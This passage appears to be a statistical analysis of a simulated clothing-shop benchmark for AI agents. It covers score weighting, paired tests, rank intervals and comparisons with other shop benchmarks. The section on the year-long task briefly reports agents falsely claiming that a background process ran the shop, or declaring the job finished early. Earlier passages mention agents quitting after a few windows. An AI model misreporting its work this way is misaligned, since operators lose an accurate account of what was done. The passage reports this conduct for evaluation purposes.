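Full marks for every model can also indicate a faulty measure. An earlier version of the benchmark divided the windows a model attended by the windows it had played, so a model that quit after 5 of 60 windows scored 1.0. In that version, 97% of runs got full marks, including 16 in which the model had quit. Raghuvanshi and colleagues now divide by all the windows in the task. Attendance still requires very little, since the script that does nothing also scores 1.0.

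Continuity scores can still be informative for weaker models. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, averaged 0.521 before training in the simulated shop and 0.741 afterwards. Part of the initial shortfall came from a limit of 150 turns per run, which the untrained model reached in 97 of 99 runs.

A stricter definition can separate strong models too. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which also simulates an online shop, measures the share of scheduled decision windows in which a model used at least one tool. The score is the lowest share in any 30-day period, and it ranged from 10.6% to 99.4%. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model, since the most profitable combination of model and software scored only 22.2%.

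In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers. Because this rate barely distinguishes the models, the paper ranks them by how far they bring the price down, which varies more.

### Why the weights hardly matter

Setting continuity aside, 20 of the 21 pairs of models are in the same order on business and reliability, so no choice of weights can reverse them. The exception is the pair of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

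Raghuvanshi and colleagues acknowledge that their weights "encode a judgment" about what matters in running a shop. When they instead used weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, or the business score alone, the ranking was nearly the same. The component scores show that this wasn't luck. The weighted average is a good summary of most of this table, even for a reader who would choose very different weights.

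Business is the lowest component for all seven models, so each model's minimum is just its business score. It is also doubtful that business is really every model's weakness, because 0.6 of a growth target and 0.6 of orders and returns measure different things.

Expressing each score as a percentage of the human experts' score changes which component is weaker for some models. DeepSeek reaches 103% of the human score on business and 90% on reliability, so reliability is now its weaker component. The same is true of Opus, with 96% and 88%. Fable is at 87% on both, and the other four are still weaker on business. A developer who wanted to improve DeepSeek's weaker component would work on business under the earlier scale and on reliability under this one.

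The human scores are a rough unit of measure, though, because they come from one selected run for each combination of task and seed, and two of those runs were second attempts after coaching. If the first completed attempts count instead, the experts' weighted average falls from 0.708 to 0.656, below both DeepSeek and Opus. A platform fault affected one of the replaced attempts, so 0.656 may slightly understate the experts' performance. Still, the paper's claim that human experts outscore every model depends on which attempts count.

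### Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol

Gemini leads GPT by 0.042 on business and trails it by 0.080 on reliability. Which model comes out ahead depends on the summary.

| Summary | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.552 | 0.538 | Gemini |
| More weight on reliability (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.608 | 0.619 | GPT |
| Equal weights | 0.720 | 0.732 | GPT |
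| Business alone, or the minimum | 0.440 | 0.398 | Gemini |
| Runs passed | 15% | 19% | GPT |

If continuity keeps its weight of 0.1, the order reverses once reliability's weight reaches about 0.31. Gemini leads if business has more than 1.9 times the weight of reliability. In the published weights, that ratio is 3.5.

Even someone who accepts those weights can't be confident that Gemini is better. The paper gives each model's average on every task, which is enough for a paired test. Gemini leads on 8 of the 11 tasks, but GPT has the two largest leads, 0.132 when the shop is short of cash and 0.106 when the biggest supplier fails. The differences average 0.014 with a standard deviation of 0.078, so the standard error is

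$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.078}{\sqrt{11}} \approx 0.023.$$

With only 11 observations, the 95% interval for the gap between the models extends 2.23 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. It runs from −0.039 to 0.066, so either model could be ahead. Detecting a true gap of 0.014 with 80% probability would take about 250 tasks.

This test treats the 11 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks. An interval for these 11 alone would require the scores of the individual runs, which the paper doesn't report.

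The published figures give only an upper limit on the error in the component scores. A score between 0 and 1 with an average of $m$ can't have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. With 99 runs per model, the standard error of the gap is therefore at most 0.070 on business and 0.061 on reliability. The gaps of 0.042 and 0.080 are both less than twice these limits. The true standard errors are probably smaller, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm even that the two models have opposite strengths.

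On a separate task that lasts a full simulated year, GPT averaged 0.783 and Gemini averaged 0.496. Gemini's low average comes mostly from four of its nine attempts, in which it claimed that a background process was running the shop and then waited. Those four averaged about 0.1, and the other five averaged 0.799. GPT also failed once, by declaring the job finished on day 185. Nine attempts are too few for a good estimate of how often either failure occurs, and the models used different agent software for the year-long task. These results therefore can't establish how the models rank on the shorter tasks.

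A developer might learn more from how Gemini lost money. In 41 of its 99 runs on the shorter tasks, it ordered no stock, and in one of those runs the inventory fell from 1,603 units to zero.

### Which places would hold on new tasks

Changing the weights can't reverse the order of DeepSeek and Opus, but using a different set of tasks might. DeepSeek's average lead of 0.033 comes entirely from two tasks, rebuilding the shop from a cold start and running it under steady conditions. The two models are level on the other nine tasks.

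Running the same paired test on all 21 pairs of models, with Holm's correction, gives a rank interval for each model. Only Muse's interval doesn't overlap any other. The other six form a chain in which each interval overlaps the next, though some of those models still differ clearly. DeepSeek is significantly better than every model except Opus, and Opus beats both Gemini and GPT on all 11 tasks.

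These intervals apply to new tasks in the same shop with the same software. The models rank very differently in other simulated shops. In MerchantBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average net assets across two agent frameworks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest of the eight models under both. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol turned ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1.43 million in a year, compared with ¥190,000 for a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

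The limit of 20 operations per window may explain part of this, since it restricts a model that earns more by doing more. Under the simpler of the two frameworks in MerchantBench, GPT made 7,257 tool calls and DeepSeek made 660. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT made 3,668 and DeepSeek made 1,337. None of the three papers tests this explanation.

The agent software also affects rankings. In MerchantBench, Qwen3.7-Max came sixth of eight under one framework and first under the other. Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran all their shorter tasks with one open-source program, goose, so we can't tell from their results how the ranking would change with another program.

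### The finished report

A report on this table could read as follows.

Seven models managed a simulated clothing shop in 11 tasks, with 99 runs per model and one agent program.

| Model | Business | Reliability | Weighted average | Lead over next model, 95% interval | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 ± 0.10 | 0.852 ± 0.07 | 0.700 | −0.032 to 0.098 | 1 to 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 ± 0.10 | 0.834 ± 0.07 | 0.668 | −0.048 to 0.123 | 1 to 4 |
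| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 ± 0.10 | 0.822 ± 0.08 | 0.629 | −0.002 to 0.088 | 2 to 6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 ± 0.10 | 0.805 ± 0.08 | 0.587 | −0.051 to 0.120 | 2 to 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 ± 0.10 | 0.719 ± 0.09 | 0.552 | −0.039 to 0.066 | 3 to 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 ± 0.10 | 0.799 ± 0.08 | 0.538 | 0.060 to 0.244 | 3 to 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 ± 0.08 | 0.644 ± 0.09 | 0.387 | | 7 |

The individual scores are not public, so the margins on business and reliability are the widest possible 95% margins for repeats of the same tasks. The last two columns treat the 11 tasks as a sample of similar tasks. Every model scored 1.000 on continuity, so the comparison leaves it out, although the weighted average includes it.

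The weights are 0.7 for business, 0.2 for reliability and 0.1 for continuity. They reflect the benchmark designers' view of what matters in running a shop and don't come from measured costs.

Every model scores lowest on business. Compared with human experts, however, DeepSeek and Opus are further behind on reliability than on business, and Fable is about equally far behind on both.

On business and reliability, each model dominates every model below it in the table, except that Gemini doesn't dominate GPT.

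The tied groups overlap. The tests can't separate DeepSeek from Opus, Opus from Fable or Qwen, or any two of Fable, Qwen, Gemini and GPT. Muse is last and isn't tied with any other model.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores best in this shop under any weights, but 11 tasks are too few to rule out that Claude Opus 4.8 is as good. The published scores don't determine whether Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol is better, so a buyer choosing between them should first decide how much profit they would give up to avoid a late order or a mishandled return.
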